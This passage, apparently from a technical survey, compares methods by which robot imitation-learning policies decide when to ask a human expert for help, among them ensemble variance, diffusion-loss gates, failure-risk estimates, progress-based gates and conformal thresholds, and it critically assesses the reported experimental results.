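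The same team's earlier method, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), gets a spread of actions with less computation by running a single network several times and switching off random parts of it on each pass. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses this kind of variance only after a run has failed. It picks the three moments with the highest variance and shows them to a person as short clips to correct. Finding the right moment within a known failure is easier than predicting whether a run will fail.

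### Can models agree far from the data and be wrong?

Laskey objects to using confidence or committees to find risky states when the distribution of states shifts. The argument has four premises:

1. The designer fits the models to the states collected so far.
2. Fitting constrains a model's output on and near those states. Elsewhere, the output depends on the form of the model and the details of training.
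3. The policy reaches states outside the collected ones, often just when it most needs help.
4. Models of the same form, trained on overlapping data, extrapolate in similar ways.

The models can therefore agree far from the data and all be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that the action is right. The argument doesn't need Premise 4 when it is applied to a single policy's confidence or to SafeDAgger's classifier, because one model can be confidently wrong.

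Suppose the expert steers back towards the centre of the track by 0.5 per metre of offset, and all the training data lie within 0.4 metres of the centre. Three linear policies learn slopes of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. At an offset of 1.2 metres, the car is on the grass, where the expert would steer at the full 1.0. The policies steer at 0.588, 0.600 and 0.612. The standard deviation of their outputs is about 0.01, but each differs from the expert by about 0.4.

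The usual reply rejects premise 4, on the grounds that the networks in an ensemble are meant to disagree away from the data. The pendulum experiment supports this reply, because the region of low variance stayed close to the labelled states. Menda and colleagues also fitted a wavy curve to eight points and found that the spread of ten networks looked much like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Zanger and colleagues' result for infinitely wide networks also supports the reply, because the variance of such networks depends only on where the training states lie.

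Even the three linear policies have a spread six times as large at 1.2 metres as at 0.2 metres, but it is still far below any sensible threshold. The spread reflects uncertainty about the slope, but the error arises because the expert's rule is not linear, which disagreement about the slope cannot reveal. So the reply works for flexible networks that start from different random weights, and much less well for simple policies. Laskey's committee consisted of linear classifiers that shared most of their data, so its poor result in the comparison with SHIV is weak evidence about ensembles of neural networks. However, a camera image has thousands of coordinates where a pendulum has two, and networks that share an image encoder can all overlook the same detail.

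Premise 2 also applies to a one-class SVM, because it is fitted to old data. But far from that data, the score of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel falls to zero, and the gate calls the expert. A classifier such as SafeDAgger's has no such default and may label an image "safe" even if it is unlike any it was trained on. Zhang and Cho argue that their classifier should be more robust than the policy, because it has its own training set and an easier problem, such as telling a crowded road from an empty one. But that set also comes from the expert's driving, so it would contain few images of a car on the grass.

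Premise 3 weakens over time because each round adds new states to the data, so the objection matters most in the early rounds and after the environment changes. In later rounds, the problem is instead a practical one, since policy-dependent scores need retraining or recalibration each time the policy changes, as *Reward-DAgger* notes.

Even when the members of an ensemble disagree as intended, their disagreement mainly measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it still misses the narrow bend that every member gets wrong.

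### Experts with several good actions

The opposite complaint is that ensembles disagree where nothing is wrong. For example, the policies may learn to pass the obstacle on different sides because the expert used both. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one way of acting, but human demonstrators often have several.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid comparing policies with one another. They use a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into a plan of several actions by removing the noise in stages. In training, a program takes the expert's actions a for an observation o, mixes in random noise ε at a random noise level t, and trains the network to predict a known target f, such as the noise. The loss is

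L = ‖f(ε, a, t) − f_θ(o, √αₜ a + √(1 − αₜ) ε, t)‖²,

where f_θ is the network's prediction and αₜ sets how much of the original actions remains. Diff-DAgger computes the same loss while the robot works:

1. The policy generates a plan for the current observation.
2. A program adds noise to this plan in 512 random ways and averages the network's loss over them.
3. The robot calls the expert if the average exceeds a chosen quantile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two steps in a row.

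At the obstacle, a plan to pass on the left or the right resembles the demonstrations that went that way, so the network removes the noise accurately and the loss is low. In an unfamiliar state, the loss tends to be higher because the network was not trained on such plans. As with random network distillation, this is not guaranteed, so the evidence for the score has to come from experiments.

Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each 100 times in simulation and checked whether requests for help matched failures. The ensemble consisted of five diffusion policies. In one version of the pushing task, two experts rotated a T-shaped block in opposite directions.

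| Task | Diff-DAgger: failures caught | Diff-DAgger: successes left alone | Ensemble: failures caught | Ensemble: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 92% | 100% | 11% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 52% | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 82% | 22% | 27% |

The ensemble's figures for the charger are doubtful because the 37% accuracy reported with them is higher than both rates, which is impossible.

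With two experts, the ensemble asked too rarely and missed 71% of failures, contrary to what the complaint implies, which is that it would ask too often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflicting demonstrations already make the variance high on the training data. The threshold is a quantile of that variance, so it rises too, and an unfamiliar state no longer stands out. False disagreement can therefore cause either unnecessary requests or missed failures, depending on how the designer sets the threshold. However, the one-expert and two-expert tests used different threshold settings, so the change between them is not due to the second expert alone.

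Better requests also led to better policies. Given the same number of expert demonstrations, the charger policy trained on camera images succeeded 84% of the time with Diff-DAgger, 49% with cloning and 37% with the ensemble. In the pushing task, Diff-DAgger completed a full round of training and threshold setting 7.8 times faster than the ensemble, mostly because it trained only one policy.

### When a choice between good actions is a reason to ask

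He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, treat several possible actions as a reason to call the expert. Their method, which later papers call UCF, also uses a diffusion policy, but looks at the directions in which the network would move the gripper:

1. A program samples many positions close to the gripper.
2. For each one, the network gives a vector that points towards where it would move the gripper next.
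3. The program sorts these vectors into clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions.
4. The score is D + αV, where D is the average of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of cluster centres, V is the variance within clusters and α is a small constant.

D is 0 when two clusters point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A person takes over for four steps when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data. Because the threshold is set at that percentile, about one ordinary step in twenty exceeds it.

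The clearest case is a robot trained to open any of three drawers, with no indication of which one the person wants. Left alone, it opened the bottom drawer in 85 of 100 runs and the middle one in 15, and never opened the top one. With UCF, the robot asked for help when it had to choose a drawer. After a person steered it in the right direction for a few steps, the uncertainty fell and the robot finished alone.

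He and colleagues measured how many steps of human control each method needed for every run to succeed:

| Simulated task | UCF | Diff-DAgger | Length of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 147.8 |
| Opening the right drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 114.8 |

On four real tasks, a person controlled the robot for about 8.3% of the steps. On the real lifting task, training on 80 steps of these takeovers raised the robot's unaided success rate from 16% to 63%, while training on 132 steps of full demonstrations raised it only to 31%.

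He and colleagues also tried the plain variance of the policy's output in the cup task. The variance was highest while the robot approached the first cup, which it could always pick up, and low while the robot inserted one cup into the other, the step where it failed. The robot's path through open air can vary a lot without affecting the task, so high variance does not necessarily mean that help is useful.

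When several actions are good, whether the policy should ask the expert depends on what the person wants. The policy can pass the obstacle on either side, but it has to choose the right drawer. The demonstrations may look the same in both cases, so a score computed from the actions alone cannot distinguish them. The designer has to decide for each task whether the policy should ask, or give the policy an instruction that specifies which action to take.

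### Confidence scores against a one-class method

A policy that chooses among a few actions usually gives each one a probability, and these probabilities provide a *confidence score* without an ensemble. The score can be the highest probability or the margin between the top two. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest is 0.6 and the margin is 0.3. The system asks the expert when the score is low.

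*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares five such scores with Deep SVDD, a neural version of the sphere method for estimating support. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, made up of grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The policy learns on one set of tasks and then faces different ones, such as larger mazes or harder game levels, with an expert program available. At each step a gate chooses whether the policy or the expert acts, and each expert step incurs a penalty equal to a share of the average reward. The final measure averages over different sizes of this penalty.

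Danesh and colleagues cannot tune the gate's threshold with the expert beforehand, so they choose it by simulating the interaction on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained policy as the learner and the normal policy as the expert.

Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. But no method was best in more than three, and calling the expert at random with a well-chosen probability beat the more elaborate methods in several. A gate trained by reinforcement learning with access to the real expert and test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, so all the simple thresholds left a lot of room for improvement.

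The comparison is a weak test of one-class methods because Deep SVDD ran on a software library's default settings, with no tuning. The paper also gives two opposite rules for when the gate calls the expert. In the main text, it calls when a state lies far from the training data, but in the appendix, it calls when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the implementation followed the appendix, the gate called the expert in the most familiar states.

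Laskey found the reverse order, with a one-class SVM well ahead of confidence, but that test had no penalty for asking more often, whereas YRC-Bench penalizes every expert step. The kind of shift may also matter. Laskey's car drifted into unfamiliar states on a familiar track. In an entirely new game level, most states may look unfamiliar, in which case novelty can't identify the few where the policy needs help.

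Danesh and colleagues also varied the inputs of the gate trained by reinforcement learning. In 15 of the 19 environments, the gate did better with the raw observation than with only the policy's internal features or action probabilities. They take this as a sign that a policy trained only to act alone does not develop easily readable information about when it needs help.

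## When unfamiliarity and the chance of failure come apart

An expert's help is most useful when the policy would fail without it. The *failure risk* of a state is the probability that the policy does not complete the task from that state. Novelty and disagreement are easier to compute than failure risk, so many gates use them as substitutes. This works only in tasks where the unfamiliar states are also the ones where the policy fails.

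### A ring on a peg and a new tablecloth

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a ring and thread it over an upright peg. In every demonstration the ring passes just above the peg, so that state is very familiar. The policy is also most likely to fail there, because an error of a few millimetres, harmless in open air, wedges the ring against the peg. Hoque and colleagues call such a place a *bottleneck*. A novelty score is low there despite the high risk of failure, and more demonstrations lower it further even if the policy gets no better at threading the ring.

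Suppose somebody puts a new tablecloth under the peg. Most of the camera image changes, but the right movements stay the same. A novelty score computed from the image stays high, so a gate based on it would call the expert for the whole run.

But the tablecloth is harmless only if the policy ignores it. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a policy cloned from demonstrations on tables of slightly different colours. The policy worked on similar colours but failed on very different ones. A program for detecting changes in a stream of data reacted to the colours even when its input was the policy's internal features, so the policy had kept colour information it did not need. The image alone doesn't show whether a new tablecloth will cause trouble, so finding out requires running that particular policy.

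Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the camera images of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. The policy failed in 43 of 100 simulated runs with unaltered images. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the successes from 57 to 17, while rescaling the colours seemed to do no harm, with no failures in 100 runs. The colour result is doubtful, because rescaling is unlikely to have prevented all the failures that occurred with unaltered images.

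*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. When the boxes had sizes and proportions outside those in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors compared features of the robots' observations with features from earlier successful runs, and all three raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. STAC, which measures the mismatch between successive plans, detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs.

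Comparing features worked well in another of Agia's tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, because unfamiliar states tended to end in failure. If a detector raises an alarm in every unfamiliar run, its alarms are right 95% of the time if 95% of those runs fail, but only 59% of the time in the box task, where 59% of them fail. The measured accuracy of a novelty score therefore depends heavily on the test conditions researchers choose.

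The table below sorts states by familiarity and by the policy's chance of success, with the behaviour of each kind of gate:

| | Policy will probably succeed | Policy will probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | Example: the gripper in open air. Gates based on a difference from the expert's action (SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, SHIV's record of mistakes) may call because of a harmless difference. The others rarely call. | Example: the ring just above the peg. Gates based on failure risk or labelled failures can call in time, and progress gates call once the ring is stuck. Gates based on novelty or ensemble variance do not call. Gates based on a difference call only if the policy's error is large. |
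| Unfamiliar state | Example: the new tablecloth, for a policy that ignores it. Novelty gates call, and ensembles may too. Gates based on the measured difference or on progress do not. | Example: the car on the grass. Novelty gates call, and ensembles of flexible networks usually do. Learned estimates of difference or failure risk may miss it for lack of data. Progress gates call once the task stalls. |

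One way to avoid false alarms about tablecloths is to test for a change in the policy's results instead of its inputs. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) does this for a robot that grasps mugs. The method uses ten attempts in a new setting to compute a lower bound on how much worse the policy performs on average, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The bound rose as the mugs' positions became harder and the policy did worse, and mugs from the training distribution set off no alarm. The test needs ten finished attempts, so a gate cannot use it to decide about the next step, but a designer could use it to check a policy in a new kitchen before relying on it there.

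### How ThriftyDAgger estimates failure risk

ThriftyDAgger (2021) uses an estimate of failure risk alongside a novelty score to detect bottlenecks. Hoque and colleagues argue that neither novelty nor the difference between the robot's action and the expert's shows how precisely the robot must act in a state.

The novelty score is the ensemble variance of five policies, averaged over the components of the action.

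The failure risk comes from a function Q(s, a), which is roughly the probability that the robot reaches a goal state if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The designer has to supply a test for whether a state is a goal state. With π(s) as the policy's action, the risk is

Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)).

A neural network learns Q from recorded steps, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The training target for Q(s, a) is

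1 if s is a goal state, and γ Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise.

The discount factor γ is 0.9999. A run in the ring task lasts at most 175 steps, so even success 175 steps away counts 98% as much as immediate success.

The outcome at the end of a run affects the targets for earlier states. Suppose that from just above the peg, the policy threads the ring 60% of the time and otherwise wedges it permanently. The threaded state has a value of 1 and the wedged state a value of 0, so Q is about 0.6 above the peg and the risk is about 0.4. The state one step earlier then also gets a target of about 0.6, and so on back to the start of the run. A small error that makes failure much more likely therefore greatly increases the estimated risk, whereas it would barely change a score based on the difference in actions.

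This example also shows a weakness in using failure risk to decide when to call the expert. If nothing else can go wrong, an accurate estimate of the risk is about 0.4 both at the first step and just above the peg. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 would call the expert at the start and waste the expert's time on the easy part. An estimate of how much the expert's help at a given moment would raise the chance of success would be more useful, but 1 − Q does not measure this. In the experiments, the risky states included ones where the robot was already stuck, such as when a ring was wedged against the peg.

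ThriftyDAgger calls the expert if either the novelty or the risk exceeds its threshold. A low risk never cancels a high novelty, because Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near the states in its training data. Elsewhere, no recorded outcome ties the network's output to what would happen. Errors can also spread between states, because the training target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. If the expert took a different action from the policy's in that next state, the value of the policy's action is a guess. Runs by the policy alone reduce this problem, and in the ring task ThriftyDAgger collected ten of them every 2,000 steps. Since the risk estimate affects the decision only when the state is familiar, ThriftyDAgger may call the expert needlessly after a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth.

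The expert keeps control until the policy's action is close to the expert's and the estimated risk is below a second, stricter threshold. Agreement between the two actions is a rough check that the state is familiar enough for the risk estimate to be reliable.

### The ring experiment

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated version of the ring task. A person first gave 30 demonstrations, totaling 2,687 actions. During the 10,000 training steps that followed, the person could take over with a keyboard. Cloning received 1,317 extra demonstrated actions instead of takeovers.

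| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Takeovers in training | Expert actions in takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 4,153 |

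Removing either signal lowered successes from 73 to 49, which suggests each finds useful states the other misses. The policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded only 57 times, even though a person who knew the task chose when to take over.

But ThriftyDAgger's policy also learned from 4.4 times as many expert actions as the version without risk and 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger, because its strict rule for returning control makes takeovers long. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more expert actions and not from asking at better moments. The number of expert actions cannot explain all the differences in performance, since the version without novelty received more of them than HG-DAgger and did worse.

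The extra actions also affect the total burden. If each takeover loses L steps to switching, the burden in training was 84L + 4,153 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 124L + 1,705 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden was lower only if L exceeded 61, not counting the constant attention that HG-DAgger requires.

In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 runs, about as many as HG-DAgger, which succeeded in 56. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 31 runs without its risk measure and 8 without its novelty measure, so novelty seems to have mattered more in this task.

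In a test on a real surgical robot, which had to lead a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of expert help in training (347 and 301 actions). Without help, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and the HG-DAgger policy in 10, while cloning never succeeded. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the first two methods.

### One person and three robots

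Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task for 350 steps. When no robot needed help, the participants played a memory game with cards, which stood in for other work. A chime announced a request, and requests from several robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and did not play. Each person tried all four methods in random order, with these average results:

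| Method | Robot successes | Card pairs found | Takeovers | Expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | – | 10.6 | 198 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots succeeded 80% more often than with LazyDAgger, and people found 58% more pairs. These results are better evidence than the training results that ThriftyDAgger picks good moments to ask for help, because here it also used the fewest expert actions. Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because the robots kept asking for help in very similar states. With HG-DAgger, they found it hard to keep track of all three robots. They rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally demanding. However, the study had only ten participants and covered only one simulated task.

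### Learning from labelled failures

Failure risk can also come from a classifier trained on whole runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) presents such a detector for vision-language-action models. These models often face tasks outside their training data and still succeed in roughly 30% to 60% of runs, so a detector that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would raise a great many false alarms. SAFE works as follows:

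1. The policy attempts several tasks, and a person or program labels each run as a success or a failure.
2. A program records the features in the policy's final layer at every planning step.
3. A small network learns to give high scores to the steps of failed runs and low scores to the steps of successful ones.
4. During a new run, the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over time.

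Successful runs alone show only what normal features look like, so any departure from them is treated as a sign of possible failure. Failed runs also show which departures are associated with failure. A new tablecloth and a dropped pot may both change the features, but ideally only the dropped pot moves them towards those of earlier failures. In a plot of the features, failing runs from different tasks gather in the same region, which supports this idea. In one run, the features entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

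The test combined four pairings of a policy with a set of simulated tasks, and kept some tasks out of training. The table gives the AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones:

| Score | AUC on training tasks | AUC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
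| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |

On the training tasks, SAFE has almost no advantage over the nearest-neighbour distance. It does better on new tasks, but mainly because of one of the four pairings, where the simple network leads by 0.135. The network leads by 0.03 to 0.04 in two others and trails by 0.04 in the fourth.

A familiar task can also look different when the robot is put to use. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE with changes such as clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their remedy is to collect extra runs with distracting objects or paraphrased instructions, and to use these both for training the detector and for setting its threshold. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine threshold settings:

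| Policy | Calling every run a failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

π0 and π0-FAST are two related vision-language-action models. SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row, but with π0 on the real robot, both do much worse than calling every run a failure. The average may understate how well both detectors perform, since it includes threshold settings a designer would probably not choose.

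Some of SAFECAST's gain may also come from having more failures to learn from. For π0 in simulation, SAFE's training data contained only 16 failures in 452 runs, and the extra runs added 15. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the detector may still do badly under changes the extra runs do not cover.

Mahato and Ren found a similar loss under shift with a linear detector for the steps just before a failure. They trained it on OpenVLA's internal activations while the black rectangle covered part of the image. Within failed runs under the same condition, its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for the spread of actions under small changes to the image. When they shifted the image around instead, the detector's AUC fell to 0.69. The training and test runs started from identical positions, so even the 0.97 is probably too high. The detector also raised an average of 3.3 separate alarms per run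 with unaltered images. Some may have been justified, but a person supervising several robots could hardly answer them all.

### Labelling the moment of failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early steps when the robot is still doing well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls this label noise, but whether it is noise depends on what the detector should estimate. If half of the runs through a state fail, half of that state's labels are "failure", and a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss correctly learns a failure risk of 0.5. But the labels are misleading if the aim is to find the moment when the run goes wrong. A gate that calls the expert at that moment would not waste the expert's time on the easy part of the run.

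Ma and colleagues therefore mark the step where the robot first clearly departs from the task and, if it recovers, the step where it does so. To save labour, they first train the detector on an automatic signal that combines the mismatch between successive plans with the size of the planned movements. They then mark only the 15% of trajectories about which the detector is most uncertain.

Training used three simulated tasks, and testing used seven new ones. FailureSpot's AUC for individual steps was 0.91 with π0 and 0.86 with π0-FAST, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for SAFE. These figures are for each method's better network. The extra labels did not help on new tasks with OpenVLA, where FailureSpot reached 0.67 and SAFE 0.68. Both were only slightly better than chance at telling failed OpenVLA runs from successful ones, at 0.56 and 0.57.

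The automatic signal alone did worse than chance for π0, with an AUC of 0.31 on new tasks for one of the two networks. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans remain consistent while it fails. Agia found a related weakness in STAC, which caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted in a consistent way. Adding a large vision-language model to assess the robot's progress from video raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Each query to the model took about 14 seconds.

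### A gate based on task progress

The gate in *Reward-DAgger*, from October 2026, relies only on an estimate of the robot's progress. A separate model, Robometer-4B, estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 from the written instruction and the camera images so far. The gate uses no estimate of support, no ensemble and no information from inside the policy. It applies two tests using Spearman's rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress only rises, −1 if it only falls and close to 0 if there is no trend.

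- The drop test calls the expert if the correlation over the last 75 steps is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that period.
- The plateau test calls the expert if the correlation over the last 225 steps is below 0.

The drop test needs a minimum fall because rank correlation does not measure how large the fall is. A steady slide from 0.62 to 0.60 gives a correlation of −1, although a drop that small may mean nothing. At the 20 steps per second used in simulation, the two periods last about 4 and 11 seconds.

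A new tablecloth does not trigger this gate if the policy and the progress model both still work with it, while a wedged ring should soon trigger it because estimated progress levels off. But the progress model can be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, and three of the four real tasks in the tests below closely resembled examples in its training data. The gate also worked on the fourth task, emptying a basket, which did not closely resemble those examples.

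On four simulated tasks, Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest of six methods on every task. The logpZO score was competitive at some settings that raise the alarm early. The comparison somewhat favoured Reward-DAgger, because it was tuned over 3,600 combinations of settings and each other method over only 43 thresholds. SAFE and logpZO were also trained on only 50 runs per task.

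Reward-DAgger depends on failure data because choosing its settings requires labelled successes and failures, but the designer doesn't have to collect more for each new task. Settings chosen on three tasks lost no accuracy on average when used on a fourth, but the alarm came about 7% later than with settings chosen for that task. Settings chosen on a single task lost between 2 and 8 percentage points of accuracy on the others.

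The real-robot tests used π0.5 as the policy and a person as the expert. After each of two rounds of corrections, the researchers retrained the policy and ran it 20 times. The table gives the percentage of unaided successes before training and after each round:

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65 | 75, then 80 | 70, then 55 | 75, then 70 |
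| Putting a marker in a cup | 20 | 30, then 40 | 25, then 25 | 35, then 40 |
| Moving bread to a bowl | 35 | 40, then 45 | 35, then 50 | 20, then 30 |
| Emptying a basket | 75 | 85, then 90 | 70, then 80 | 70, then 80 |

Each checkpoint was tested in 20 runs on the real robot, so a single run changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. Across all four tasks, the final policies succeeded in 51 of 80 runs with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 39 before training. Reward-DAgger's lead could be due to chance. In simulation, with 100 runs per checkpoint and three repetitions, it had the highest final success rate on two of four tasks and was competitive on the other two. The real-robot comparison omits SAFE and logpZO because they would have needed new runs after each update, and calibration on only 20 runs was very unstable.

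*Reward-DAgger* also reports a "return on human effort", which is the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of runs in which the expert takes over. For the final block-stacking policies, it was 0.643 with Reward-DAgger and 0.513 with ThriftyDAgger. In a test of 20 runs, these values correspond to calls to the expert in 8 and 19 runs, respectively. Without help, Reward-DAgger's policy failed only 4 of 20 runs, so the gate called the expert in at least 4 runs that the policy would have completed. The same policy would have scored 0.80 with a gate that never called the expert, so for a fairly good policy this measure can be higher when the gate never asks for help.

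A progress gate reacts only after a failure has begun to show. An arm may miss the same grasp for several seconds before the plateau test triggers a request for help. That delay matters little if the object is a marker on a table, but a car on a cliff road may make good progress until it goes over the edge, and by then the expert cannot help. *Reward-DAgger* acknowledges this limit and suggests adding a model that predicts the outcome of the robot's actions before the robot carries them out.

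## From a score to a request: thresholds, takeovers and timing

To turn a score into a request, the designer has to set a threshold and decide what to ask the expert for and when the expert's part should begin and end. These choices can affect the result as much as the score does.

### Fixed thresholds and budgets

The simplest threshold is a fixed number. This works if the score has meaningful units, as with SafeDAgger's limit of 0.05 on the difference in steering. But ensemble variance and the error of random network distillation have no natural scale, so the designer has to search for a suitable value on each task, which can use up expert labels.

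In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues replace this search with a *budget* α, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. They set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of all states the policy has visited, so with α = 0.01, 1% of those states score above it. Novelty and risk have separate thresholds, so the share of flagged states can reach 2α.

The thresholds for returning control also come from data. The expert keeps control until the estimated risk is below the median for the states the policy has visited and the difference between the two actions is below its average on the expert's states.

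A budget that sounds small can still mean frequent interruptions. Suppose a gate flags 1% of steps, and a run lasts 175 steps, the maximum in the ring task. If the steps were independent, the probability of at least one alarm in a run would be

1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.83.

In practice, a score changes gradually, so alarms cluster. Clustering leaves the average at 1.75 flagged steps per run, but if those steps come in bursts of seven, there are only 0.25 bursts per run. If the bursts are independent, about 22% of runs would contain an alarm. The number of interruptions therefore depends on how the alarms cluster, which the budget does not control.

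A budget also does not depend on how good the policy is. If the program recomputes the quantile after each round, requests do not become rarer as the policy improves. The same is true of SHIV's fixed ν.

### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a quantile that guarantees a limit on false alarms, even with few data. To control the number of runs with a false alarm, the designer can use the highest score in each run, since a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The procedure is:

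1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in fitting the score.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n values and set the threshold at the m-th smallest, where m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the acceptable false alarm rate.

With 19 successful runs and a false alarm rate of 10%, m = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 maximum scores. The maximum score of another successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

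This 10% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, the threshold has about an 8% chance of being so low that more than 20% of successful runs trigger an alarm. Nineteen runs also can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 runs.

The guarantee does not cover the share of failures caught, because the procedure uses no failed runs. If the score were a random number drawn once per run, the threshold would still keep false alarms to 10%, but it would catch only 10% of failures. To find out how many failures a gate catches, the designer has to test it on failed runs.

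The calculation also requires the old and new runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Retraining breaks this condition because the new policy visits different states. If the score uses the policy's features or the growing training set, retraining also changes the score of any given state. After retraining, the designer needs new successful runs to restore the guarantee. Moving the camera or changing the objects also breaks exchangeability, although the designer may want the extra alarms in that case.

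The CRSAIL rule in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* shows how far the actual rate can differ from the nominal one. CRSAIL applies the same formula to the nearest-neighbour distances of single states from the first cloned policy's runs, so setting the threshold requires no expert labels. In the main tests α was 0.93 or 0.95, so nearly all of that policy's states would have triggered a request.

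Over all of training, however, CRSAIL requested only 3.4% as many labels as DAgger for balancing a double pendulum, 28% for pushing an object and 37% for a hopping robot, because the threshold stayed fixed while labelled states accumulated. Adjusting α therefore changes how often the policy asks, but α does not predict the number of requests. Lower values were also risky. With α = 0.5 on the pushing task, only 60% to 80% of training runs reached the expert's level, depending on the size of the initial dataset.

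On the hopping robot, ThriftyDAgger needed 28% as many labels as DAgger, and fewer than CRSAIL. The expert usually fell after a few hops, so the labelled data already included states like those just before a fall, and distance to labelled states could not single them out.

### Adjusting the gate while the robot works

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which keeps adjusting its estimate of the policy's error during a run. It places an interval around each action the policy proposes and checks whether the expert's action, when there is one, falls inside. For a single action component, the distance q from the policy's action to the edge of the interval changes as follows:

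qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ / pₜ) (eₜ − α) oₜ

Here oₜ is 1 if the expert supplies an action at step t and 0 otherwise, and eₜ is 1 if that action lies outside the interval and 0 if it lies inside. The probability that the expert supplies an action is pₜ, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. The robot calls the expert when the interval becomes wider than a fixed limit.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and the expert acts at 20% of steps. An expert action outside the interval raises q by 0.045, and one inside lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one expert action in ten falls outside. Dividing by pₜ makes up for the steps at which the expert doesn't act.

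Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of actions outside the interval approaches α in the long run for any sequence of data, so the method does not need exchangeable runs. This guarantee can hold only on average over when the expert happens to act, because q never changes if the expert never acts. They also note that real deployments are finite. In the example above, if the policy's error never exceeds 0.1, the bound for a 100-step run still allows the share to differ from 10% by up to 15 percentage points.

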